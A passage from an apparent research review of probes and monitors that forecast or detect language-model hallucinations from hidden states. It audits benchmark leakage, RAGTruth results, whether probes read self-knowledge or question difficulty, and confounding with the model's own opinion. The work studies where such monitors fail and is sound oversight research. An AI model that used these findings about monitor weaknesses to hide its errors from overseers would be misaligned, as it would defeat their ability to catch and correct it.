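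In the first of these tests, the model read each question together with an answer that another model had already written, so the test was not a forecast. The hallucinations were also factual errors, not unfaithful outputs. Laraspata and colleagues conclude that a conflict alone is not enough to predict hallucination, which agrees with the two-by-two table. But their results are weak evidence that conflict and hallucination are unrelated, because probes can fail on new datasets even when the task stays the same, as Mrykhin and Malykh's did. A more direct test would record the conflict and the outcome for the same prompts, as Qi and colleagues did.

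### How often a conflict leads to a contradiction

Even a perfect conflict detector has low precision as a forecaster if the model usually follows its context. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single conflicting passage in 94 to 100 percent of cases. For those four models, an alarm on every such conflict would be right at most 6 percent of the time.

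Other experiments found contradictions more often. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) gave three models passages that contradicted their earlier answers. Without intervention, the models repeated those answers in 17 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In the tool study, about half of Llama-3.1-8B's calls under conflict were wrong, so the same perfect detector would have about 50 percent precision there.

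A conflict can also be present in the input without affecting the model's reasoning. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, call a conflict in the input "objective" and one that becomes active during reasoning "effective". They tested three models that process images and text, using inputs built to contain a conflict. The conflict became active in 78 to 90 percent of responses, depending on the model. Their probes detect active conflicts while the model is writing rather than forecasting them from the prompt.

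A model may point out that a document conflicts with its own answer and still follow the document. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested models on prompts that all contained such a conflict, and about a third of the responses mentioned it. For every model, these responses were more likely than the others to keep the model's own answer. But some still adopted the document's answer, especially those from the Gemini and Qwen models. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often. A conflict score that forecasts contradictions well for one model may therefore need a different threshold, or retraining, for another.

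## An audit of hallucination benchmarks and detectors

A monitor's score also depends on the test dataset, and some popular datasets reveal the answer. *PARALLAX*, an audit by Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu, tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. All 22 ran on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few also ran on eleven other models.

Most of the audited detectors use hidden states from a finished response, and the others use output probabilities or compare several sampled answers, so the audit does not test forecasts. It is indirectly relevant to forecasting because forecasting studies use some of the same datasets and need the same controls.

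### Answers inside the prompt

In a realistic test, the model writes an answer and someone labels it afterward. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, four of their datasets instead give the model text that already contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one. These datasets are HaluEval (general questions), MedHallu (medicine), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and a set of legal questions. The paper's diagram of this format shows the words "Correct" and "Hallucination" in front of the two answers. A probe can then score well by picking up cues in the supplied text, whether or not the model would have made the mistake itself.

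One method in the audit compares the hidden state just before the answer with the one just after it. It reached an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval and MedHallu, where the "before" state already encoded the answer's text. On RAGTruth, a dataset without this leak, it scored 0.57.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured the leak with a baseline called TxtEmb, which uses no information from inside a model. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, with higher weights for rarer words, and calculates how similar two lists are. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treat any method that scores within 0.05 of this baseline as suspect.

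The 0.98 needs a caveat. The paper's formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which gives one score per question, so the baseline could not tell the two answers apart. The baseline probably compares the answer being tested with the reference instead. In that case it uses the correct answer, which a detector in use never has. A fairer baseline would be a text classifier given the same text and training labels as the probe.

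### High scores on supplied answers

Other studies with supplied answers also report near-perfect scores. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each input was a HaluEval question with a supporting passage, followed by either the correct answer or a hallucinated one, and the probe read the last token. The AUROC was at least 0.997 for every model.

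A much cruder measure, attention entropy in the first layer, also did well, scoring 0.866 to 0.941. It is a single number for how widely the last token spreads its attention. Aiersilan attributes the result to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, and attention can also spread more widely because a text is longer. The correct and hallucinated answers may therefore differ in length or wording, which a text-only baseline could check.

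Aiersilan's probes did even better on simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000. The statements come from a list of only 78 facts, so a sample of 400 must repeat many facts, and the same fact can appear in both the training and the test data.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an average AUROC of 0.952 for logistic regression on three models and three datasets of supplied answers. They trace most of the signal to a single direction, the mean shift:

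δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average hidden state for hallucinated answers and μ₀ the average for factual ones. Scoring each answer only by its position along δ gives an AUROC of 0.834. Removing δ from the hidden states lowers the AUROC of logistic regression to 0.499.

That drop would happen with almost any two groups of texts, although Lee and colleagues count it as evidence of a genuine hallucination signal. It would be just as large if δ encoded writing style. A linear probe's average score for a group is w · μ + b, where μ is the group's mean. Removing δ gives both groups the same mean, and therefore the same average score whatever the weights, so the probe has little left to distinguish them.

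Two other tests are more informative. Answer length alone had an AUROC of only 0.511 to 0.610, so length explains little of the result. Shifting hidden states along δ made Qwen2.5-7B less truthful on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and removing δ made it more truthful, so δ affects which of the supplied answers the model selects.

The probe for supplied answers did not transfer to answers that the model wrote itself. In a small test on 817 TruthfulQA questions, it had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers with Qwen2.5-7B. When Lee and colleagues used the same mean shift to score the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477. A probe trained on the model's own answers might do better, but the high score on supplied answers is not evidence of how well it would do.

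Scores like 0.997 and 0.952 show that hidden states can separate one set of supplied texts from another. They may also show that hidden states encode whether a statement is false. Detecting a model's own errors is a different task, because the model assigned those errors enough probability to generate them. A model may easily identify "The capital of France is Berlin" as false, but it is unlikely to write that sentence.

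Benchmarks that pair the same question with two different answers cannot test a forecast, because a monitor that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish between the answers. Aiersilan's study shows this problem in methods that sample new answers to the question and measure how much they vary. These methods had AUROCs between 0.425 and 0.541, because the variation is almost unrelated to which supplied answer the test has paired with the question.

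### Results without the leak

The audit tested the leak most directly by having the model write its own answers to HaluEval questions. The test used DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, which applies logistic regression to the differences between hidden states at four layers. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on the supplied answers to 0.62 on the model's own.

Detectors that read only text show a similar gap. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors, and all had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval, with the best reaching 0.996. F1 was about 0.7 or lower on datasets of naturally generated answers to questions with supplied documents. Lower base rates in those datasets may explain part of this gap.

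Hussain and Kantarcioglu then used two datasets that they describe as freely generated. The first, HaluBench, contains questions from several fields, and an automatic judge provided the labels. On Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.915, and SAPLMA, which reads one layer at the final token, reached 0.911. Both averaged about 0.88 across all twelve models.

The paper treats these scores as genuine detection, but its own tables cast doubt on that. TxtEmb needs a hallucinated answer and a reference for each question. The main table gives its AUROC on HaluBench as 0.77, although a diagram puts it near 0.50. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval still scored 0.725 on HaluBench, so the two datasets may share some cues. The best method also needed only about 20 training examples to reach its usual score on HaluBench, which suggests that good and bad answers differ in some obvious way. Without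 a text classifier trained on the same answers, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.91 score reflects wording.

The second dataset, *RAGTruth* (2024), tests faithfulness more directly because human annotators marked the unsupported words in its summaries, answers and descriptions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and call the dataset an unsolved benchmark.

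The paper's main table does not fully support this. It lists one method at 0.39 and another, which measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled responses, at 0.78. Either the 0.78 is an error or at least one method worked. The sample was also small, with 500 responses. An AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.06 if the test used all of them, or about 0.12 if it used only the 100 left over from training.

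### Who wrote the RAGTruth responses

Llama-3.3-70B very likely did not write the responses that the probes were judging. The human labels in RAGTruth belong to responses from six older models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, three sizes of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. None of them is among the audit's twelve models, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not describe collecting new human labels. Llama-3.3-70B was probably reading other models' text, so the near-chance scores are weak evidence about whether a model's hidden states reveal its own unfaithful outputs.

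The same problem probably affects HaluBench. The audit lists one set of 250 good and 250 bad answers for all twelve models. If each model had written its own answers, the number of bad ones should have varied.

However, reading another model's text does not by itself explain the failure. *Grounding Probes* deliberately uses an "observer" model to read other models' responses, and its pooled AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, given earlier, are for RAGTruth. The probe also worked on responses from a model left out of training, with an AUROC about 0.02 lower. Asking the observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728.

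The observer's hidden states depend only on the text it reads, so its probe is a kind of text classifier. The probe's success does not show that the model that wrote the response had any internal sign of the error.

### Other detectors on RAGTruth

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest check on the audit. Four models wrote their own responses to RAGTruth tasks, and SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 when tested on each model's hidden states, compared with 0.46 in the audit. But GPT-4o-mini labeled these responses, so a probe may partly predict how that model grades. *OpenHalDet* also averaged hidden states over the answer, whereas the audit's version of SAPLMA used the final token's.

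*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, a detector that also reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the response. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. RAGLens records each feature's highest value in the response and keeps the features that carry the most information about the label. It then learns a separate curve for each of these features to convert its value into a contribution to the risk score.

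Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, set the harder task of finding the individual words that the source does not support. One probe scored each token separately, and another used a recurrent network to process the hidden states in sequence. Both probes used the model that had written the response.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that RAGTruth also contains a shortcut, because the type of task helps predict whether an output is unfaithful. Llama-2-7B produced unsupported content in 86 percent of its descriptions of structured data, 52 percent of its answers and 46 percent of its summaries. A rule that flags every description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. A probe could easily learn this rule, because a linear probe on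 Llama-2-7B's hidden states perfectly recognized the distinctive format of the structured data.

| Study and detector | Hidden states read | Who wrote the responses | Labels | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PARALLAX*, 22 methods | Llama-3.3-70B | Probably other models | Human, per response | 0.43–0.57 in the text |
| Li and colleagues, SAPLMA | Four Llama and Qwen3 models | Same model | GPT-4o-mini, per response | 0.70–0.78 |
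| Dubanowska and colleagues, logistic regression | Llama-2-7B | Same model | Human, per response | 0.80 pooled, 0.64–0.69 within tasks |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAGLens | Llama-2-7B and 13B | Same model | Human, per response | 0.84 and 0.90 |
| *Grounding Probes*, linear | Four observer models | Six other models | Human, per response | 0.88–0.89 pooled, 0.77–0.88 within tasks |
| Itkin, linear | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Same model | Human, per word | 0.54–0.57 |
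| Itkin, sequential | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Same model | Human, per word | 0.63–0.64 |

The table is evidence against the claim that hidden states carry no usable signal on RAGTruth. The task shortcut raises some of the higher scores, but the logistic regression by Dubanowska and colleagues and the observer probe both stay above chance within each task. RAGLens scored 0.84 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.71 for the shortcut alone.

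Too little training data is a likely reason for the audit's low scores. *Grounding Probes* used 15,090 labeled responses, while the audit had about 400. For Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT has 49,164 inputs, so it can easily fit chance patterns in 400 examples. *Grounding Probes* reports the same problem on a smaller scale. Its AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on training data than on test data before the hidden states were compressed to 512 numbers, and about 0.01 higher afterward. Hussain and Kantarcioglu varied the size of the training set on RAGTruth, but only up to 400 responses, where the scores were still unstable. The choice of layer is a less likely reason. The audit used upper layers and the observer probes used middle ones, but in a single-layer comparison on HaluBench, DRIFT's AUROC rose from 0.793 at 40 percent of the network's depth to 0.898 at 85 percent. That comparison did not include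 RAGTruth.

Itkin's low scores have a different explanation. Only 5.6 percent of the words in RAGTruth are unsupported, and the typical unsupported passage is five tokens long. Because most words in a bad response are supported, a signal in the hidden states that the response as a whole is risky helps little in finding the unsupported ones. The result shows that hidden states were a poor guide to the location of the error. Itkin's conclusion that the model does not know it is hallucinating is too strong, because other studies found a signal in the same Llama-2-7B when they scored whole responses. Itkin's own detector, which uses only the text and other models, scored 0.770 and 0.833 on the same two models' responses.

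The task shortcut matters most for forecasts because a monitor can recognize the type of task from the prompt, before the model writes anything. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's prompt-only probes scored 0.56 to 0.67 on RAGTruth, below the 0.71 that the task rule gives for Llama-2-7B. A forecasting study that pools the three tasks should therefore also report results for each task.

### Checks worth copying

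Every probe needs a text-only baseline that reads the same text. Even a very simple baseline can do well. In *Grounding Probes*, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering, compared with 0.858 to 0.870 for the observer probes, but it was no better than chance on summaries. Lee and colleagues also tested length, but a trained text classifier would catch many more shortcuts. For a forecast, the matching baseline should read only the question and any supplied text.

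Shuffling the labels can reveal whether a procedure produces good scores when there is nothing to learn, but what it tests depends on which labels are shuffled. Hussain and Kantarcioglu kept the trained probe fixed, shuffled the test labels 30 times, and got an average AUROC near 0.50. Any probe would average close to 0.50 on this test, because random labels have no relation to its scores. The spread of the shuffled results is more useful, since it shows how high the AUROC can get by chance. A stricter test shuffles the training labels and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the AUROC on the real test labels is still consistently above 0.5, the procedure has a leak. Neither version detects a shortcut such as answer length, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label.

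For DRIFT on HaluBench, the audit gives a bootstrap interval of 0.889 to 0.938, which is about the width expected from testing on all 500 answers. The paper's described split leaves only 100 answers for testing, which would give an interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.97. A report should therefore state how many good and bad cases the interval is based on.

The audit verifies in detail only scores above 0.85. Low scores need checking too, since a programming error or too little training data can make a working method look useless. One way to check them is to take a detector that is known to work and run it on the same cases. If an observer probe trained on the full RAGTruth training set had also failed on the audit's 500 responses, the problem would probably lie in the sample or its labels.

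The last check is to test the probe on a dataset not used to train or design it. Dubanowska and colleagues trained logistic regression on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, with an AUROC of 0.51. Probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored 0.45 to 0.56. In the audit, a DRIFT probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, so it usually ranked good answers as riskier than bad ones. Leaving out one of the six RAGTruth models, as *Grounding Probes* does, is an easier test because the tasks stay the same. That is enough if only the model will change, but a developer who expects new kinds of prompts needs to leave out a task or a whole dataset.

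## Whether the monitor reads self-knowledge or question difficulty

A forecasting probe can pass every check for leaks and shortcuts and still only detect questions that are hard for almost any model. A probe that reads self-knowledge should also forecast when the monitored model will fail on questions that a similar model gets right.

### A correctness direction that transfers

One argument for self-knowledge is that some probes keep working when the questions change. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on short-answer questions. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, then subtracted the average for questions the model went on to answer wrongly from the average for those it answered correctly. This gives a direction, like the mean shift of Lee and colleagues, and a hidden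 state further along it forecasts a correct answer. The researchers computed the direction from trivia questions and applied it unchanged to five other question sets.

For comparison, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the questions instead of the model's hidden states. A separate OpenAI model produced these embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a text's meaning. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models, with all methods trained on trivia.

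| Test questions | Direction in hidden states | Embedding, logistic regression | Embedding, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

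On trivia, the boosted trees beat the direction for all six models, so the hidden states were not needed to forecast errors there. The direction did much better than the trees on three of the other sets and slightly better on medals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that the hidden states contain information about the model's own competence that the meaning of the question does not provide.

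The type of classifier could explain part of that advantage. Boosted trees can fit complicated patterns, and they did best on trivia but usually worst elsewhere. A difference between two averages is even simpler than logistic regression, and it might transfer better regardless of which vectors it is computed from. Computing the same difference on the embeddings would test this.

The direction may also track fame. Among the birth years Mistral-7B gave correctly, the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and the lowest were for the actor Jim Carter and the filmmaker David Keith. Any large training corpus contains more text about Darwin than about Carter. An embedding built to summarize meaning may retain little of this difference, but the hidden states of a second language model would probably retain more.

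The trivia direction barely predicted whether the model would solve the word problems, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. A direction computed from the word problems was 65 to 67 percent accurate on them, compared with 50 percent for the trivia direction. So the hidden states carry some information about whether the model will solve a math problem, but along a different direction. This is evidence against a single general signal that the model is about to be right.

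### Another model as the outside observer

Even a probe that beats a text baseline may be reading question difficulty rather than self-knowledge. Kazei found that hidden states contributed much more on Llama 3.2 3B than on Qwen3-1.7B. On two sets of trivia questions, using Llama's hidden states improved accuracy in predicting correct answers by 21 to 25 percentage points over the best prompt baseline. The probe kept about 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when it was transferred between datasets. But the baselines used only features such as words and topic, and a classifier fitted to a few hundred questions cannot learn from these which singers or films are well known. The probe may be using Llama's general knowledge of the world, which other models share.

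A stricter comparison gives the outside observer the same kind of knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on multiple-choice questions, and reports that Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. However, the predictor also saw the answer, so Qwen could have done better just by knowing more of the correct answers.

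Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, removed the answer. They gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and saved the hidden states at the last question token. For each target model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on those of the other two models and of an embedding model. All of these probes learned from the same labels, namely whether the target's answer was correct. The measure of self-knowledge is

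gap = AUROC from the target's own states − best AUROC from another model's states

The tests used three sets of factual questions without supporting documents (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). With a fourth, larger model, Qwen3-32B, added as a possible observer, the gap between the target's own states and other models' states in predicting errors was between −0.012 and 0.021 on the full factual test sets. In mathematics, other models' states did as well as the target's own or slightly better. Only Gemma's states were consistently better than other models' at predicting its own factual errors. Gemma's states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' errors, so they may just represent questions better.

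### Questions on which the models disagree

The near-zero gap could hide some self-knowledge, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's states reveal whether Gemma will succeed, a probe can use that to predict whether Llama will.

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 400, both are wrong on 400, and each is the only one right on 100. A probe on B's hidden states predicts perfectly whether B will be right, but has no other information about A. When used to forecast A's errors, it catches 400 of the 500 and raises 100 false alarms on A's 500 correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.80. On the 200 questions where only one model is right, its forecasts for A are always wrong, so its AUROC is 0.

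Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on the disagreements. Training on the disagreements alone would have ruined the test. In the example, B is right on these questions exactly when A is wrong, so a probe on B's states would learn to reverse B's success signal and reach an AUROC of 1 without any information specific to A. A probe trained on all questions instead learns the usual relation between the two models, which fails on the disagreements.

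On these questions, the target's own states did better in factual recall for all three models and all three datasets. With Qwen3-32B among the observers, the gaps were 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. The paper summarizes the advantage as about 5 percent, which is a share of the distance to a perfect score:

share = (AUROC from own states − AUROC from other states) / (1 − AUROC from other states)

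For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gap of 0.034 is 6.8 percent of that distance. The best outside probe must therefore have had an AUROC of about 0.50, and the probe on Gemma's own states about 0.53. By the same calculation, the own-state AUROCs on all nine combinations were between roughly 0.50 and 0.57. These are averages over layers, and choosing the best layer raised the largest gap to 0.081. Even then, a probe on the target's own states was only slightly better than chance at forecasting which of these questions the target would miss.

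The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Any information it contains about the other model's success improves its forecasts when the models agree and worsens them when they disagree. The gap therefore combines the benefit of the target's self-knowledge with a penalty from the other model's self-knowledge. It is still evidence that hidden states contain information specific to their model, because a probe that detected only shared difficulty would get neither the benefit nor the penalty. But it overstates how much better the target's own states are for forecasting.

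The factual gap was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model retrieving facts from its own memory. They also reduced each question to its names and nouns, and probes on the resulting hidden states kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Much of the forecast therefore depends on which people and things a question mentions.

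The advantage did not appear in mathematics. On MATH, the average gap was within about 0.01 of zero. On GSM1K, the other models' states did better, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. One explanation is that the structure of a problem determines its difficulty, and every model can represent that structure. Another is that the models wrote solutions of up to 2,048 tokens, and a state saved at the end of the question may come too early to show where the working will go wrong.

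### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Difficulty depends on the solver. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Their probes' forecasts had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with these ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. A baseline using word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74 for the student ratings and 0.25 to 0.47 for the models' success rates.

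The probe trained on the model's success nevertheless predicted that model's failures better than the student ratings did. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode a notion of difficulty specific to themselves. The result distinguishes models from students, but it doesn't show that this notion differs between models. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) compared the readings of a difficulty probe across four reasoning models and found rank correlations of at least 0.926 between every pair. Visible features of the problems explained about half of the variation in the readings. Many models may therefore share the same sense of difficulty.

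Simple measures of difficulty can even do better than hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, models had to write conclusions that follow from a list of premises. The four-feature baseline beat every pre-answer probe in transfer tests. Its features included the number of premises, the depth of the reasoning and the length of the prompt. A longer chain of reasoning has more steps that can go wrong, and the baseline can account for this without access to the model.

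Once the model had written its conclusion, a baseline using ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, scored higher than the hidden-state probe. In transfer tests with labels based on keyword matching, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two language models judged the answers of a 4-billion-parameter model, the baseline reached 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probe reached 0.818 and 0.837. The small models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. A larger model's errors are likely to look more complete, so the baseline might do worse on larger models.

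Changing the labels also reduced the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7 to 5.5 percent. With the keyword labels, a probe could score well by predicting the grading rule, and this false signal persisted in transfer tests because every test set used the same rule.

### Two answers to the same question

A list of difficulty features is never complete, so a probe that predicts better than those features might be using one nobody measured. Comparing two sampled answers to the same question avoids this problem, because the question is identical for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used both controls on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules.

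The probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in answers that had not yet stated a result. On the first set of questions its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to those tokens. The apparent gain of 0.243 shrank when a second test, on 1,164 new questions, also gave the baseline six facts about each question, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof:

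| Information used | AUROC on the second set |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Adding the hidden states to the fuller baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The test set had 59 wrong answers, too few to show whether the gain is real. The question features included which option was correct. This made the comparison fair because the hidden states already encoded that option, but a monitor in use would not have this feature.

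The study also fixed a flaw in how earlier versions had combined hidden states with baseline features. Those versions compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of baseline features, and in one dataset the baseline features kept only 0.011 percent of the weight. The combined probe was therefore effectively a hidden-state probe. The second test compressed the hidden-state numbers first and then added the baseline features.

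In 73 pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for token probabilities and question features. Question difficulty cannot explain this result, but the model's pace might. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually stated its result sooner. The probe ranked 76 percent of pairs correctly when the wrong answer came sooner, but only 52 percent when the correct answer did. It may therefore detect that the model is rushing to a conclusion. As described earlier, a small language model trained on the visible text did about as well, so the sign of rushing was visible to an outside reader.

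The result did not clearly hold in two other tests. The probe ranked 53 percent of pairs correctly on mathematics word problems, and 57 percent for a related model on the same logic questions. Both intervals included chance.

An evaluator can't use this control for a monitor that reads only the prompt, but could hold the question fixed and vary the model instead. For each question that exactly one of two models gets right, the evaluator would apply each model's own probe to that model's hidden state and check whether the successful model gets the higher score. The evaluator would first have to put the two probes' scores on a common scale. The disagreement test by Ashuach and colleagues is similar, but it compares different questions with one another.

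### Correctness or the model's own opinion

A probe trained on correctness may also pick up whether the model believes its answer. Models usually believe their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so ordinary test sets cannot separate belief from correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each was correct. Right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed help separate the two. For example, a model may answer 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" and give an 86 percent probability that this answer is correct.

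Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Lu computed a direction as the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, but used the last token of the answer. Lu computed the direction from mathematics questions and tested it on questions about film actors, or the reverse. Across all eight combinations of model and test, the probability that an endorsed wrong answer scored higher than a rejected right one ranged from 0.567 to 0.874. The direction's AUROC for detecting correctness on these cases was therefore 0.13 to 0.43, worse than chance.

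Question difficulty does not explain the result, because Lu calculated the direction from one right and one wrong answer to each question. Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and for the model's opinion. The opinion direction still tracked the model's opinion in all eight transfers, while the correctness direction tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Transfer between datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects correctness, because a signal of the model's opinion can transfer as well or better.

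These cases are deliberately unusual, and Lu kept only those in which the model was fairly sure of its verdict, so the experiment does not show how often a probe goes wrong in ordinary use. Lu's probe also reads the answer, which a forecast cannot do. But the direction in *No Answer Needed* is similarly ambiguous. Questions to which the models volunteered "I don't know" had especially low scores, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction could represent confidence. Such a signal would at least concern the model as well as the question, but it would still predict the model's confident errors poorly.

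Evidence of self-evaluation is stronger after the model has answered. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own trivia answers. Hidden states at the line break after an answer predicted which of its wrong answers Gemma would flag, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the analysis. The best combination of stated confidence and other visible signals reached 0.715. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the hidden states at the line break also restored much of Gemma's ability to detect errors. Such interventions test whether the model uses a signal. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* ran a similar test on a pre-answer difficulty signal and found no such use. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction changed the probe's later readings but not how long the model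 reasoned.

### What a difficulty reader is good for

An operator who wants to catch errors doesn't need the monitor to read self-knowledge. In the example with models A and B, the probe on B's states catches 80 percent of A's errors with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, although it has no information specific to A. A monitor based on self-knowledge would be no more useful if it had the same two rates and the base rate of errors were the same.

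A monitor that reads question difficulty has some practical advantages. The operator can use it on a model whose hidden states are inaccessible by running the same prompts through an open model and probing that model's hidden states. The operator still needs graded answers from the monitored model to train the probe. The monitor may also keep ranking prompts reasonably well after a model update, because the old and new versions will probably make errors on many of the same questions. If the new version makes fewer errors, however, the forecast probabilities will need recalibrating.

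A monitor that can only tell hard questions from easy ones is useful only when difficulty varies. It doesn't help a customer who sends only hard questions, just as a pure conflict detector doesn't help when every prompt contains a conflict. It will also miss gaps specific to one model, such as a well-known fact that the model lost during later training.

Spending more computation on hard problems can also weaken the relation between difficulty and error. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent and the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information remained in a less accessible form.

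If a monitor reads only question difficulty, its success in forecasting errors does not show that the model knows it is about to be wrong, could report the coming error if asked, or is concealing something when it answers confidently. To argue for self-knowledge, a developer would have to show that the model's own states forecast its errors better than a comparable model's states do, including on questions where only one of the two models fails. Showing that the model also uses that information would require an intervention on its hidden states.

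## Errors that a model makes consistently

A monitor that mainly picks up a model's confidence will miss the errors that the model makes confidently. Its AUROC can still be high, because AUROC averages over all the errors in the test set, and confident errors may be a small share of those. Two studies therefore scored monitors separately on different groups of errors. One grouped errors by how the model arrived at the answer, and the other by whether the model repeats the same wrong answer when sampled several times.

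### Errors that rest on an association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of" followed by a name. The prompts contained no source text, so the errors are factual errors.

Cheang and colleagues start from the idea that a wrong answer can come from the same learned association as a right one. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text. A model can use this link to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but the same link can lead it to give Chicago instead of Honolulu as his birthplace. The researchers call this kind of error an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned little about the person and guesses, for example answering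 "Portland" for the birthplace of someone called Brenda Johnston.

To sort the errors, the researchers reran each prompt with attention blocked from later tokens to the person's name, so that those tokens could not draw information from it. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A large shift means the answer depended on the name. They counted an error as associated if its shift was above the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16 percent of its errors were associated.

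This cut-off is strict. If the shifts for correct answers are spread evenly around their average, half of the correct answers also fall below it, so some "unassociated" errors may rest on a real but weaker association.

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two types of error, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. The probes read the prompt, so their outputs are forecasts. The table gives AUROCs for Llama, with two simple measures for comparison.

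| Information used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
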